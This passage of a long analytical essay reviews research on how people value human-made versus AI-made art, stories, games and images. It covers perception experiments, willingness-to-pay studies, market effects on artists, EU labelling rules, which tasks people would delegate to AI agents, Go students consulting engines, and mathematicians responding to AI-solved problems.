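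*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) reports a similar result for music. Of the listeners who preferred an AI-made calm piece to a human-made one, 94 percent had mistaken each for the other. Among those who identified the calm pieces correctly, only 14 percent preferred the AI's. That 14 percent is probably only one listener out of seven, because so few identified the pieces correctly.

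### Does the belief come first or the liking?

These results may mean that suspecting a person made a picture leads people to enjoy it more, just as a label saying so does. Or people may treat their liking as evidence, so that if a poem moves them, they conclude that someone must have meant it. Porter and Machery suggested this about the readers in their study, and Chen and colleagues call it the "beauty-is-human" inference.

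On the first reading, people enjoy the picture partly because they think a human made it, so its supposed provenance is part of its value to them. On the second, they may get all their pleasure from the picture itself and merely draw the wrong conclusion about where it came from.

Each explanation has some support. Other participants in Porter and Machery's experiment were given labels, and those who thought they were reading named poets rated the poems 0.81 points higher than those who thought they were reading AI poems. Without labels, people rated the poems they believed were written by humans 0.89 points higher than the rest. The difference was therefore about as large when the experimenter supplied the belief as when people formed it themselves, which is what we would expect if belief raises liking. The comparison is imperfect because the human label also gave a known poet's name. The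 link in the picture test was also strongest among people who dislike AI art and so have the most reason to care who made a picture.

But the link was still 16.6 points among the people who think most highly of AI art. Some respondents also gave the other kind of reasoning in their own words. When people explained a verdict on a picture by citing things like beauty, soul or emotion, the verdict was "human" 80 percent of the time. Only 1.7 percent of explanations did this, though people don't always know or say why they made a guess.

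The order of the questions doesn't show whether liking a work leads people to think a human made it, or the reverse. The poetry readers gave their rating first, but they could have begun to suspect who the author was while reading. People may also want their answers to be consistent, or may sense an intention in a picture that makes them both like it and think a human made it.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could distinguish between the two readings. It relies on an older finding that a good mood makes people more satisfied with their lives in general, unless someone points out where the mood came from. In a version for art, participants might all look at the same pictures while pleasant music plays. The experimenter would tell half of them that the music tends to make pictures more enjoyable, and tell the other half something equally distracting but irrelevant. All participants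 would then say how much they like each picture and how likely it is that a person made it.

| If this is right | What the remark about the music should do |
|---|---|
| Belief raises liking | Little, since it says nothing about who made the pictures |
| Liking is taken as evidence of a human maker | Weaken the link, since people now have another explanation for their pleasure |

The remark would have to leave people's attention and how they look at the pictures unchanged, which is hard to guarantee. The result could also fall in between, because both processes may operate at once and reinforce each other.

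The answer matters for rules that require labels on AI work. If believing that a human made a work creates some of the pleasure, an honest label removes that part. But the label could correct a mistake without reducing enjoyment if people only inferred a human maker from their pleasure. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated an image, learned that AI had made it, and then rated it lower. Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, describes readers who often preferred AI-written stories until they found out who had written them. These results suggest that honest labels reduce enjoyment somewhat, although people who rate the same thing again after learning one new fact may feel they are expected to change their rating. Lower ratings don't necessarily mean lower sales, either. When Abel and Johnson put an AI label on a short story, readers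 rated it lower but were willing to pay just as much to finish it.

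## What people pay for human-made work

Many people say they would pay more for something a person made, but when researchers give them money to spend, they usually pay almost no extra for it.

### What people say they would pay

In *Struggle Premium* (2024), Sultana, Islam and colleagues asked 70 people whether they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work, and 51 (72.9 percent) said yes.

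That figure is weak evidence. Even a random sample of 70 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. Sultana and colleagues recruited people who view digital creative work at least weekly, and 71 percent of the participants were students. The question was yes-or-no with no amounts, so someone who would pay a penny more counted the same as someone who would pay double, and nobody had to buy anything. Participants had also just looked at sample artworks accompanied by signs of effort, which the researchers had included to influence how people saw the works.

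The preference for human work was probably genuine, though. On a five-point scale from "definitely human" to "definitely AI", participants averaged 1.73. If Sultana and colleagues numbered the answers in that order, this is a strong preference for the human work, although they interpret it as a weak one.

According to Columbia Business School, participants in earlier research by Horton, White and Iyengar valued art with an AI label 62 percent lower than art with a human label. This figure looks more like a price, but it too reflects only what participants said the art was worth.

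### Lower ratings, similar payments

Besides collecting ratings, Abel and Johnson had 654 readers stop halfway through the story and bid part of their bonus, or minutes of typing, to read the ending.

| What Abel and Johnson measured | Difference between the AI label and the human label |
|---|---|
| Rating of the story | 0.28 standard deviations lower with the AI label |
| Money offered | 0.2 cents (1.1 percent) |
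| Typing work offered | 0.04 minutes (1.7 percent) |
| Time spent reading | About 2 percent less with the AI label |

Only the difference in ratings was larger than chance would easily produce.

In general, readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending. If the label had lowered payments at the same rate, the AI group would have offered about 0.28 × 4.8 = 1.3 cents less. Abel and Johnson can rule out an effect on payments of more than 0.18 standard deviations, which is good evidence against a large premium, but they probably could not have detected a drop of 1.3 cents.

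After making their offers, 36.6 percent of the readers said they would pay more for human writing and 1.5 percent said they would pay more for AI writing. Among those who said they valued human writing more, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but barely changed their offers.

These readers may have been sincere. When Abel and Johnson asked for reasons, 81 percent said human writing was more meaningful, and 64 percent said they cared about writers' livelihoods. But the experimenters deducted the price from the reader's bonus, and no writer would receive the money, so a reader who wanted to support writers had no reason to offer more.

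Stopping in the middle of the story may also have hidden a preference, because a reader who would never open an AI-written story in a bookshop had already read half of this one and might want to know how it ended. Abel and Johnson point to the similar reading times as a partial check, since readers could choose from the first line how carefully to read. But the participants, unlike bookshop customers, were paid to read.

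### Art auctions and the average buyer

In *No Silver Lining*, Lane (2025) describes auctions he ran with Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker, in which people bid real money for human-made and AI-made artworks. Bidders showed no general favouritism towards the human works, but their demand for the AI works depended on their attitude to AI.

To test for such favouritism, researchers have to stop differences in quality from affecting the bids. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), a plan for a larger follow-up, describes one way to do this. Online participants first guess who made each picture, and the researchers keep only the pictures that people can't reliably identify as human or AI work. Other participants, who don't know who made the pictures, say what they would pay for them. The researchers use these answers to choose human and AI pictures with a similar range of values. The bidders then learn who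 made the pictures on sale.

The plan uses a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. As with the BDM method, participants do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Each participant has £12 to spend on prints or mugs with haiku. The mugs should help show whether results for art also hold for more ordinary goods.

Some human artists could charge more even if the average premium is near zero. Suppose one buyer in ten would pay $3 extra for a human-made print and the other nine don't care. The average premium is 30 cents, which a small experiment could easily miss. But an artist who sells only a few hundred prints a year can sell to just the buyers who care. If those buyers can find the artist and believe the prints are human-made, the artist can charge almost $3 more than an AI competitor. Lane similarly expects human labour to survive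 better in economies where more people dislike AI.

### Computer games with and without a human designer

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the most detailed test in 2026, with three studies involving 1,025 American participants and more than 1,600 computer games. In the first study, the same amateurs designed and bought games, and offered 10 cents more for the AI's games than for each other's. Because the amateurs might simply have been bad designers, the researchers recruited 180 people with creative jobs for the second study, including 51 from the video game industry. In the third study, 549 new participants bought games made by the amateurs, the professionals and the AI.

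The human designers had some advantages over the AI. They sent three rounds of instructions to a coding agent and could play the game between rounds. In the AI-only version, a language model received a single request to make the game more creative, engaging and fun, and it wrote one paragraph of instructions for the same coding agent. The model never tested or revised the result.

Buyers still preferred the AI's games. They offered 0.16 standard deviations less for the professionals' games, and rated the AI's games as more fun, creative and polished. Although the human games came from hundreds of different designers, the best of them were no better than the best AI games.

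Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that the AI won by having more ideas. Amateurs wrote an average of 60 words of instructions per game over three rounds and professionals wrote 89, while the AI wrote 235 in its single message. If they are right, the comparison may exaggerate the AI's advantage over professional designers at their normal work. A professional who has months to make a game can collect far more ideas than one who spends 50 minutes on three games, though an AI could also do more with that time.

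### Telling buyers who designed the game

To look for provenance value, Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers who had designed each game and left others to guess. If buyers want a person involved, the AI's lead should shrink when they know who the designer was:

human premium = AI's lead without labels − AI's lead with labels

With both studies combined, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them, so the estimated premium was 0.8 cents, which could easily be due to chance.

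The labels gave buyers new information. Without labels, buyers in the third study thought there was a 59 percent chance that a person had designed an AI-designed game and a 58 percent chance that a person had designed a human-designed one. With labels, they correctly recalled the designer 93 percent of the time.

The third study also tested whether concern for livelihoods, which many of Abel and Johnson's readers expressed, influenced buyers' preferences. Some buyers learned that the human designer would receive whatever they offered, while others learned that their offer wouldn't affect the designer's pay. Which of these they learned made no detectable difference to how much they favoured either kind of game.

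The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 cents on the 0.8-cent premium, so the true premium could plausibly be anywhere from about −5 to 7 cents. A 7-cent premium would roughly cancel out the AI's lead. In the first study alone, the lead fell from 11.8 cents to 7.5 when buyers saw labels. A modest human premium would produce such a drop, although chance could also explain it. Späth also found that the BDM method can understate real differences, which is another reason not to treat the premium as exactly zero.

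A more basic limit is that an AI coding agent wrote the code for every game, including those counted as human-designed. Buyers knew this, because the label described the designer as "another participant who worked with an AI". The experiment therefore tests whether people will pay for human direction of an AI. It doesn't show what they would pay for a game that a person programmed alone, or for a hand-knitted jumper.

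Raj, Berg and Seamans found that readers penalized a story written with an AI's help as much as one written entirely by AI. If game buyers think the same way, they would have seen little difference between the two labels, and even those who care a lot about human work would have had little reason to pay more for the "human" games.

The games also gave buyers little reason to care about the maker. Buyers played each one for about a minute and knew nothing about the designer as a person. Conlon and Schwardmann say that familiarity between makers and buyers might produce a premium even though labels didn't. They expect their results to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about books and music, where a few stars earn most of the money.

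### What the designers expected

The designers did not see this coming. Conlon and Schwardmann asked them to predict what buyers would offer, with a small reward for accuracy.

| | Amateurs | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer they predicted for their own game | 52 cents | 55 cents |
| Average offer they received | 37 cents | 35 cents |
| Lead over the AI they predicted before seeing its idea | 9 cents | 17 cents |

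The professionals were more overconfident than the amateurs. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game, and predicted that the AI would do better. They could recognise a better idea, but hadn't expected an AI to produce one. If other creative workers make the same mistake, they may not retrain until they have already begun to lose work.

Watching the AI also led people to design games that buyers found more fun, creative and polished, although buyers didn't offer significantly more for them. The designers were slightly less proud of these games, by 0.14 standard deviations, and offered slightly less to have them posted on a public website. Their enjoyment of designing didn't clearly fall, nor did the amount they would pay for a personal link to their game.

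The drops in pride and in offers for the website were barely statistically significant, and Conlon and Schwardmann tested several outcomes, so one or both could be flukes. If they are real, they suggest that a better machine reduces the satisfaction of showing your work to others but leaves most of the pleasure of making it. That would fit Lee Sedol's complaint about no longer being the best. Bradford's theory can't easily explain the drops, because watching the AI design a game didn't make designing one any easier.

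Conlon and Schwardmann point out that if AI took over this kind of work, economic statistics would not capture the enjoyment the makers lost. GDP counts what people produce and earn, so a country that switched to AI-designed games would look richer even if thousands of designers missed their work.

### Why exclusivity might favour people

A premium for human-made work may be easier to find among things that not everyone can have, such as an original painting, than among things that anyone can copy, such as a computer game or a short story.

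Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, argue that people enjoy owning something more when others want it and can't get it. In their model, what you would pay is:

offer = value to you + α × (how much more the keenest excluded person values it than you do)

The bracket counts as zero if no excluded person wants the thing more than you do, and α measures how much you enjoy having what others can't. Suppose a T-shirt is worth $4 to you and $7 to someone who isn't allowed to buy it. If α is 0.9, you would pay 4 + 0.9 × 3 = $6.70. Imas and Madarász estimated α at around 0.9 in one experiment, but they warn against relying on the exact number.

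In that experiment, 118 people came to a laboratory in groups of four, six or eight and could offer to buy a T-shirt designed for the study. In some groups, the experimenter rolled a die to choose one to three people who weren't allowed to buy. There were enough shirts for everyone else, so the remaining buyers weren't competing. Their median offer was $5, compared with $2.50 in groups where everyone could buy.

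Imas later described this in *What will be scarce?* as willingness to pay roughly doubling. The median did roughly double, but the average rose by nearly 50 percent, according to the original paper. In a later experiment with 100 people and an art print, median willingness to pay rose by 50 percent when participants knew that a random 40 of them wouldn't be able to buy it.

Imas and Madarász auctioned a single T-shirt in each group to test whether exclusion raised bids just by making the shirt seem valuable or making the remaining buyers feel lucky. When the die excluded two people out of six, the other four bid nearly 60 percent more on average than people in groups of six with nobody excluded. But when the experimenter openly excluded the people who wanted the shirt least, bids stayed close to normal. This fits the model, because there is nothing special about owning something that the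 excluded people didn't much want.

None of those experiments involved AI. Imas connects them to AI through newer work with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44 percent to the value of human-made prints but only 21 percent to the value of AI-generated ones. Imas thinks this is because people see anything an AI makes as reproducible, however few copies the seller promises.

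We can't tell from the percentages whether people already valued mass-produced human prints more than AI ones. Suppose bidders would pay $10 for either print when many copies exist. They would then pay $14.40 for the human print and $12.10 for the AI print if each were the only copy, or 19 percent more for the human one.

This could explain why experiments with stories and games found little or no premium. But buyers may want more than scarcity, because the AI print gained less even when it was supposedly just as rare. Either buyers doubted that it would stay unique, or they had another reason to want the only copy of a human work, perhaps because an original records a unique creative act, as Newman and Bloom suggest. An experiment could separate these explanations by convincing buyers that nobody could generate the AI picture again. If the gap between the human and AI prints disappeared,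 doubts about scarcity would be enough to explain it.

Imas gives no sample size or margin of error for the two percentages, so the difference between them needs to be confirmed before it can support his larger forecast that demand will shift towards human services.

### Artists after AI pictures arrived

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied what happened when AI-made pictures began to compete with human ones on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art with more than 100 million registered users. In October 2022 the American company Anlatan released NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, AI had made about 22 percent of the illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of the comics, because the generator couldn't keep a character looking the same from one panel to the next.

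Kim and colleagues used the comic artists as a comparison group:

effect of AI = change among illustrators − change among comic artists

Uploads by illustrators who didn't use AI fell by an estimated 10.1 percent relative to uploads by comic artists. The estimated fall was 14.3 percent for creators who linked to commercial pages, such as paid subscriptions. Comparing illustrators with comic artists removes anything that affected the whole site equally, such as a holiday or a change in its popularity. For example, if illustrators had posted 15 percent less and comic artists 5 percent less, the estimate would be a 10 percent fall.

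Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks each. A bookmark isn't a payment, but creators on Pixiv earn money by turning viewers into subscribers or commission customers. Uploads and bookmarks fell most for franchises that attracted the most AI pictures. The illustrators most exposed to AI tried to avoid it by using different tags and drawing characters from more franchises.

Pixiv's viewers may still have cared who made a picture, despite these results. Someone who prefers human art but looks at only 50 pictures a day will see fewer human ones when AI pictures fill the search results. Kim and colleagues suggest showing the two kinds on separate pages, which would make it easier for viewers to act on a preference. But any preference viewers had was too weak to protect human illustrators' share of attention. Comic artists may also have less protection now than in 2022, because image generators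 have improved.

Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* found a larger effect on DeviantArt, another art site. After the site introduced its own image generator in November 2022, digital artists who didn't use AI published 21 percent fewer works, compared with artists who made physical crafts. But DeviantArt also began putting artists' work into AI training data by default, so some artists may have published less to keep their work out of that data rather than because they were losing their audience. Kim and colleagues add that studies of the most productive artists tend to overstate the damage, since the top 1 percent of artists on Pixiv cut back disproportionately.

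### What image buyers chose

Stock-image sites offer better evidence on buying because their customers choose pictures under a paid subscription. In December 2022, one of the largest sites began accepting AI-generated images if sellers labelled them. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares the kinds of image the site now allowed AI to supply with the kinds for which it still banned AI, such as pictures containing brand names. The sample covers more than 3.2 million images from 62,000 artists and producers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

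Total sales rose by 39 percent where the site allowed AI images, while sales of images made without AI fell substantially. The number of active sellers rose by 88 percent, even though sellers who didn't use AI left at a rate of about 23 percent. Production of images without AI fell by around 800 a month, while AI sellers added roughly 5,700.

The site charges the same for every image, so any extra value customers placed on human-made work could show only in which images they chose. Labels helped them find human-made pictures, which cost no more, but many still chose AI pictures.

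These customers were mostly businesses, bloggers and journalists who needed an illustration. A journalist looking for a photo of someone filling up a car wants a picture that fits the article and probably never thinks about the photographer. The picture's value to them is close to pure outcome value, so we can't infer that the same people would buy an AI-generated painting for their living room.

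Fewer human sellers left markets where the pictures mainly showed people. The site requires a signed release for anyone's likeness, and Goldberg and Lam think this helped human photographers stand out. But in small niche markets, production switched almost entirely to AI. That is bad news for artists who hope to escape the competition by specialising in a subject rather than building a personal following.

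By contrast, Rogelberg reports that online customers prefer human-made assets, but they may only have been avoiding bad products. On the stock-image site, reviewers checked every submission for technical quality and originality, so customers saw fewer bad AI images.

### Certificates and compulsory labels

Buyers can pay extra for human work only if they can identify it. Sellers could certify work as "human-made", as food producers certify vegetables as organic. It is hard to find public sales figures showing whether such certificates bring in more money. Abel and Johnson noted in January 2025 that online retailers had begun to require labels on AI-generated books, but that nobody had studied the effect on sales.

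Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that certifying that a person directed an AI would add little to the price of a cheap digital product. Certifying that work was done without AI might add more, but it would be harder to check. An author can ask a chatbot for a plot and then write the chapter by hand, leaving no trace of the conversation in the manuscript.

The European Union takes the opposite approach and requires labels on AI output. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, though for clearly artistic or fictional works they can do so without spoiling the audience's enjoyment.

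These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt confirms. An amendment to the Act, dated 8 July in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), gave some companies more time. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the delay applies only to marking synthetic content, not to disclosing deepfakes, and only for systems that were on the market before 2 August. The extra time ended on 2 December 2026, when BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported that the marking duty was taking effect.

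Machine-readable marks are meant for software, so someone browsing a print shop may never notice them. They will affect what people buy only if shops and websites detect them and show them to customers. Even then, an unmarked picture could be human-made, or it could be an AI-generated picture whose mark someone had removed. Human artists who want to charge more would still need some way to prove that they did the work.

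### When buyers pay more

Buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's market found the AI's games better by about 7 cents' worth, so a human designer would have needed a premium of about that much for human-made work to match the AI at the same price.

The evidence on what people pay gives two reasons to expect a premium for human work. Buyers who dislike AI pay less for its work, so human makers can charge more if they can reach those buyers and convince them the work is human. Exclusivity also seems to add more value to human work than to AI work, which favours originals and small editions over files that anyone can copy.

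People may also pay more for human-made work under other conditions, but the experiments here haven't tested these with real money. Fuchs and colleagues' work on handmade goods suggests that people would pay more for a human-made gift to someone they love. They might also pay more if they know the maker or can see that the maker did the difficult part without AI. A portrait commissioned from a local painter for a wedding anniversary meets almost all of these conditions. None of them apply to a picture for the top of a company newsletter, so the buyer will probably choose whichever one looks best.

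## What people want to keep doing themselves

People may value both doing an activity and its result. In surveys, they say they would still hand much of their work to an AI they trusted. Some also hand over things they say they want to do themselves, as happened at an online Go school.

### What people would hand to an agent

An AI agent is a program that can carry out a multi-step task for someone, such as finding and paying for a flight. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do them completely. The study used 45 tasks, five from each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one random task from each area on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it).

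| Area | One of the five tasks | Average answer (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Making flashcards and quizzes | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Workplace | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
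| Creative work | Drafting stories or articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Writing a journal | 1.51 |

Mental health stands out because 32 percent of answers were "none". Creative work is close to the middle of the scale, and only 18 percent of people wanted to keep all of it.

Several of the tasks in the learning area, such as making flashcards or summarising papers, look like preparation for learning. That may explain the area's high score, even though nobody else can learn French for you. But students may learn something from writing their own flashcards, and the survey doesn't show whether people considered this.

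People may give a task a low score because they expect the AI to do it badly, rather than because they want to do it themselves. Mental health was also the area where people trusted an AI least, at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for travel. Wheeler and colleagues gave people who wanted little or no automation a list of reasons to choose from, including the danger of mistakes, the personal nature of the task and enjoyment of doing it. They don't report how many people chose each one.

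People who trusted the AI more wanted more automation, by 0.47 points for each extra point of trust. Those who worried more that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less, by 0.08 points for each extra point of worry. The expected difference between people at opposite ends of these five-point scales is about 1.9 points for trust and 0.3 for worry about fulfilment. Worry about privacy had no detectable association with how much automation people wanted once the analysis accounted for their other answers.

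This comparison probably understates how much fulfilment matters. The analysis adjusts for which task people were judging, so it compares only people who judged the same task. If nearly everyone finds keeping a journal fulfilling, their shared reluctance to hand it to AI is counted as an effect of the task rather than of fulfilment.

People who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should do the task. About 66 percent of the usable answers asked for help or collaboration, 48 percent asked the AI to do the task itself, and 26 percent asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. They may be right, but only 8.8 percent of answers explicitly asked for review, approval or similar control.

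All of the tasks were hypothetical, and 62 percent of the participants had a positive attitude toward AI. People who dislike AI would probably keep more of the tasks for themselves.

### Which tasks workers want automated

At work, people may also refuse to give tasks to an AI because they might lose their jobs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated 844 of their computer tasks from 1 (they didn't want an AI to do any of it) to 5 (they wanted it to do the whole task). Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared losing their job.

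The average answer was above the midpoint for 46.1 percent of all tasks, but for only 17.1 percent of tasks in arts, design and media. Workers in that field said they would use AI for research or to organise their work, but not to create the content. This fits Hirji's view of achievement, which implies that people should be happy to hand over the chores around an activity but not its core.

Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was weak (−0.28). Enjoyment accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in how tasks ranked, and even that may be too high because the researchers had just asked people to think about enjoyment.

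Among workers who at least moderately favoured automation, 69 percent said it would free their time for high-value work. That reason would no longer apply if AI took over the high-value work too, and some of these workers might then change their minds about automating the rest of their work.

Shao and colleagues also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a task needs a person.

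| Level | How the work is divided |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI does the task entirely on its own |
| H2 | The AI needs a little human input to do its best |
| H3 | Person and AI are equal partners and do better together than either alone |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | The AI can't function without continuous human involvement |

Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations chose H3 most often. Editors were the only occupation in which most tasks got an H5. Shao and colleagues also had AI experts rate the same tasks, and for 47.5 percent of them the workers chose a higher level than the experts thought necessary.

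The researchers interpret this as a desire for more human agency. But they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is a question about what the AI can do. An editor who answered H5 may love editing, or may have seen a chatbot edit a manuscript badly. The answers date from early 2025, and agents can now do much more without help. Workers who chose high levels because they doubted the AI should therefore choose lower ones today, while the answers of those who like the work should have changed much less.

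### Work made alone and work made with AI

We can learn more about process value by asking people about things they have actually made. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) did this in three studies with 651 people in total, who all used AI at least twice a week. Each person recalled one creative work they had made alone and one made with AI, in random order, and rated both.

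The table shows averages from the second study, which had 250 British participants. All the scales run from 1 to 7.

| | Made alone | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Felt authentic while making it | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| The work contains love | 5.60 | 3.92 |
| Effort | 5.39 | 3.86 |
| Uniqueness | 5.42 | 4.21 |
| Quality | 5.38 | 4.92 |
| Guilt | 1.41 | 1.84 |

The love score combines three items, including "It contains love". Fuchs and colleagues used similar questions to study why buyers like handmade goods, and Carson and colleagues used them to study makers. The gap in love was more than three times the gap in quality, so people thought the AI-assisted work was nearly as good but felt much less attached to it. In the third study, with 200 Americans, the love scores were 5.81 and 4.69.

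Carson and colleagues then tested whether love could explain why work made with AI felt less authentic. Their mediation analysis divides the gap in authenticity like this:

total gap (1.24) = part that goes with love (0.68) + the rest (0.56)

Love therefore accounts for about 55 percent of the gap. Adding effort, uniqueness, quality and expensiveness to the analysis reduced the part associated with love to 0.51, still much larger than the part associated with effort (0.16) or any of the other factors.

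This doesn't show that a lack of love makes work feel inauthentic, because people who felt they were being themselves might say afterwards that the work contained love. The third study tested this by trying to change participants' love for their work. After recalling the work they had made alone, half of them wrote about the parts they had felt passionate about, and the other half about parts they hadn't. Neither love nor authenticity differed significantly between the two groups, so the causal question remains open. Carson and colleagues suggest that love for one's own work is hard to shift, and scores close to 7 also left little room for increases.

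A bigger problem is that people chose when to use AI. Suppose someone writes a wedding poem alone and uses a chatbot for the tennis club newsletter. The poem will contain more love than the newsletter, but that would be true even if the chatbot had never existed.

There are signs of this in the data. In the second study, 59 of the works people had made alone were crafts, hobby projects or DIY, compared with 25 of those made with AI. This difference can explain at most about half of the gap in love scores. Even if every such project scored 7 and everything else scored 1, the gap would be only 34/250 × 6 = 0.8 points. But people may also have chosen the same way within each category, as with the poem and the newsletter.

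Works made mostly by AI felt only slightly less authentic than those where it helped a little, with a correlation of −0.13. If AI itself removed the feeling of authenticity, one would expect a much larger difference. Carson and colleagues take the weak correlation to mean that almost any use of AI weakens the feeling, but we would see the same result if people mostly used AI in projects they cared less about.

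The researchers chose recalled works because they doubted that people would feel much love for something they made in an experiment. That is reasonable, but only an experiment that assigns people to work with or without AI could separate the effect of AI from the effect of which project people chose. The studies also can't show whether people would want to stop using AI. All the participants used it regularly, and in the two studies that measured guilt, average guilt about work made with AI was only about 2 out of 7.

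### Lee Sedol and the players who stayed

When Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in November 2019, he told the Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024, he told the New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game.

At the start of 2016, the year Lee played AlphaGo, one unofficial ranking placed him about fourth among human players, but he could still hope to overtake the few above him. His pleasure in playing seems to have depended on having a chance of being the best. Suits's account of games doesn't predict this, because AlphaGo didn't change Go's rules or make the game less difficult.

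His case is also hard to interpret because he was 36, had already won 18 world titles, and had been in a long dispute with Korea's professional Go association.

Most Go professionals kept playing, and the game records show that they got better. Ke Jie complained that the openings had become painful to watch, but he went on playing. They may still have lost something. Go is their living, and few of them had ever expected to be the best in the world, so they lost less to AlphaGo than Lee did. Shin Jin-seo, now the top player, was a teenager during Lee's match and has spent nearly all of his adult career with superhuman engines.

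### Students who looked at the answer

Ashe Vazquez Nuñez began teaching at an online Go school in 2020 and in 2026 published an account of how students there used engines. The school ran a practice league with no prizes or ratings, so the teachers didn't expect anyone to cheat. Then they noticed students playing better than the teachers could. Vazquez Nuñez estimates that about half of the students consulted an engine in at least one game, and that one in ten did so habitually.

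Some students later confessed, and Vazquez Nuñez interviewed many of them. Most had meant to play a normal game, but when they reached a difficult or annoying position, they looked at the engine already running on a second monitor. Others wanted to avoid seeming incompetent in front of the school, so they used the engine to make sure no move lost more than a certain number of points. They all said they remained in control of their play and could still think and improve for themselves.

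Vazquez Nuñez thinks they were wrong about that, and compares them with mathematics students who resat a first-year algebra exam. Those students could follow each step of a proof and had memorised the rules for matrices. When the professor set simple questions of an unfamiliar kind, many came out saying the exam had little to do with the course. They had felt they understood the subject until they had to use it without their notes. Collins (2026) quotes the account at length in a blog post, *We will happily disempower ourselves*, and says many students Collins has taught behaved similarly.

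One objection from readers was that Go players have always copied moves they didn't understand, from masters or from online collections of standard sequences. Understanding sometimes comes later, so copying can be a stage of learning. That is a fair point about study, but those players still had to remember the moves and decide when to use them, which the students didn't have to do.

Another reader thought the main harm was to the opponent, who had wanted to play a person and could have played an engine at any time. The opponent loses provenance value even if the student learns a lot. This view is compatible with Vazquez Nuñez's claim that the students were also harming themselves.

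A third objection was that the students may have got what they wanted. If they cared more about their standing in the school than about skill, the engine helped them. This probably describes some students, but it is a weaker fit for those who looked out of curiosity and said they were still improving.

The account has no test of whether the students learned anything. An easy one would have been to compare how well habitual users and other students played without an engine at the start and end of a year. Gaessler and Piezunka found that chess players improved by training against computers, so using a machine doesn't always prevent learning, though those players had to find their own moves. One reader described a middle course in chess games where engines were allowed, trying moves the engine didn't recommend and working out why they were worse.

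### Feeling in control and understanding the choice

Another reader distinguished two meanings of agency, feeling in control and making your own choices with understanding. We use the second meaning here. The Go students seem to have had the feeling without the understanding. They felt in charge because they chose whether to look at the engine and could have rejected its move. But if they couldn't say why the move was good, they had no basis for rejecting it.

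How much this matters depends on the task. The person who wanted to approve appointments needs to check only the time and place, not how the agent found the slot, so their feeling of control is justified. In Go, choosing the moves is the activity, so a student who approves an engine's moves has given up what makes the game worth playing.

People's reports of feeling in control are therefore poor evidence that they still have agency. Better tests are to see what they can do without the tool or to ask them to explain a choice. Vazquez Nuñez's students could probably have learned to work without the tool and explain their choices, since Shin Jin-seo also looks at the engine's moves but tries to work out the reasons for them.

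### Problems that only need solving once

Mathematicians now face the same problem with research. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow, in 88 hours, according to *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고* (홍, 2026). Days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in English in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, Cornelißen, 2026).

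New understanding in mathematics is hard to measure directly, but solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of it because, as Cornelißen explains, whoever solved one had usually found a new method. An AI can now produce a solution before anyone understands it. The medallists add that understanding takes time and conversation between people.

Understanding doesn't fit neatly into outcome value or process value. It is a result, but it has to occur in someone's head, so an AI company can give a mathematician a proof and might help them understand it, but can't do the understanding for them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that what counts as understanding has always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and Nguyen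 expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in much the same way.

That is a good answer for mathematicians who mainly want to understand theorems, but a less satisfying one for those who also want to discover them. Peter Scholze, one of the medallists who signed, compares mathematical ideas to children, who need years to grow. In a statement published by the University of Edinburgh, he says he thinks about his own ideas without AI.

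Other mathematicians have more mixed feelings. Miek Messerschmidt, a lecturer in Johannesburg, gave Anthropic's Claude a problem that had been a dead end, and Claude solved it within half an hour. Messerschmidt told Coda Story that this was a relief but also disconcerting.

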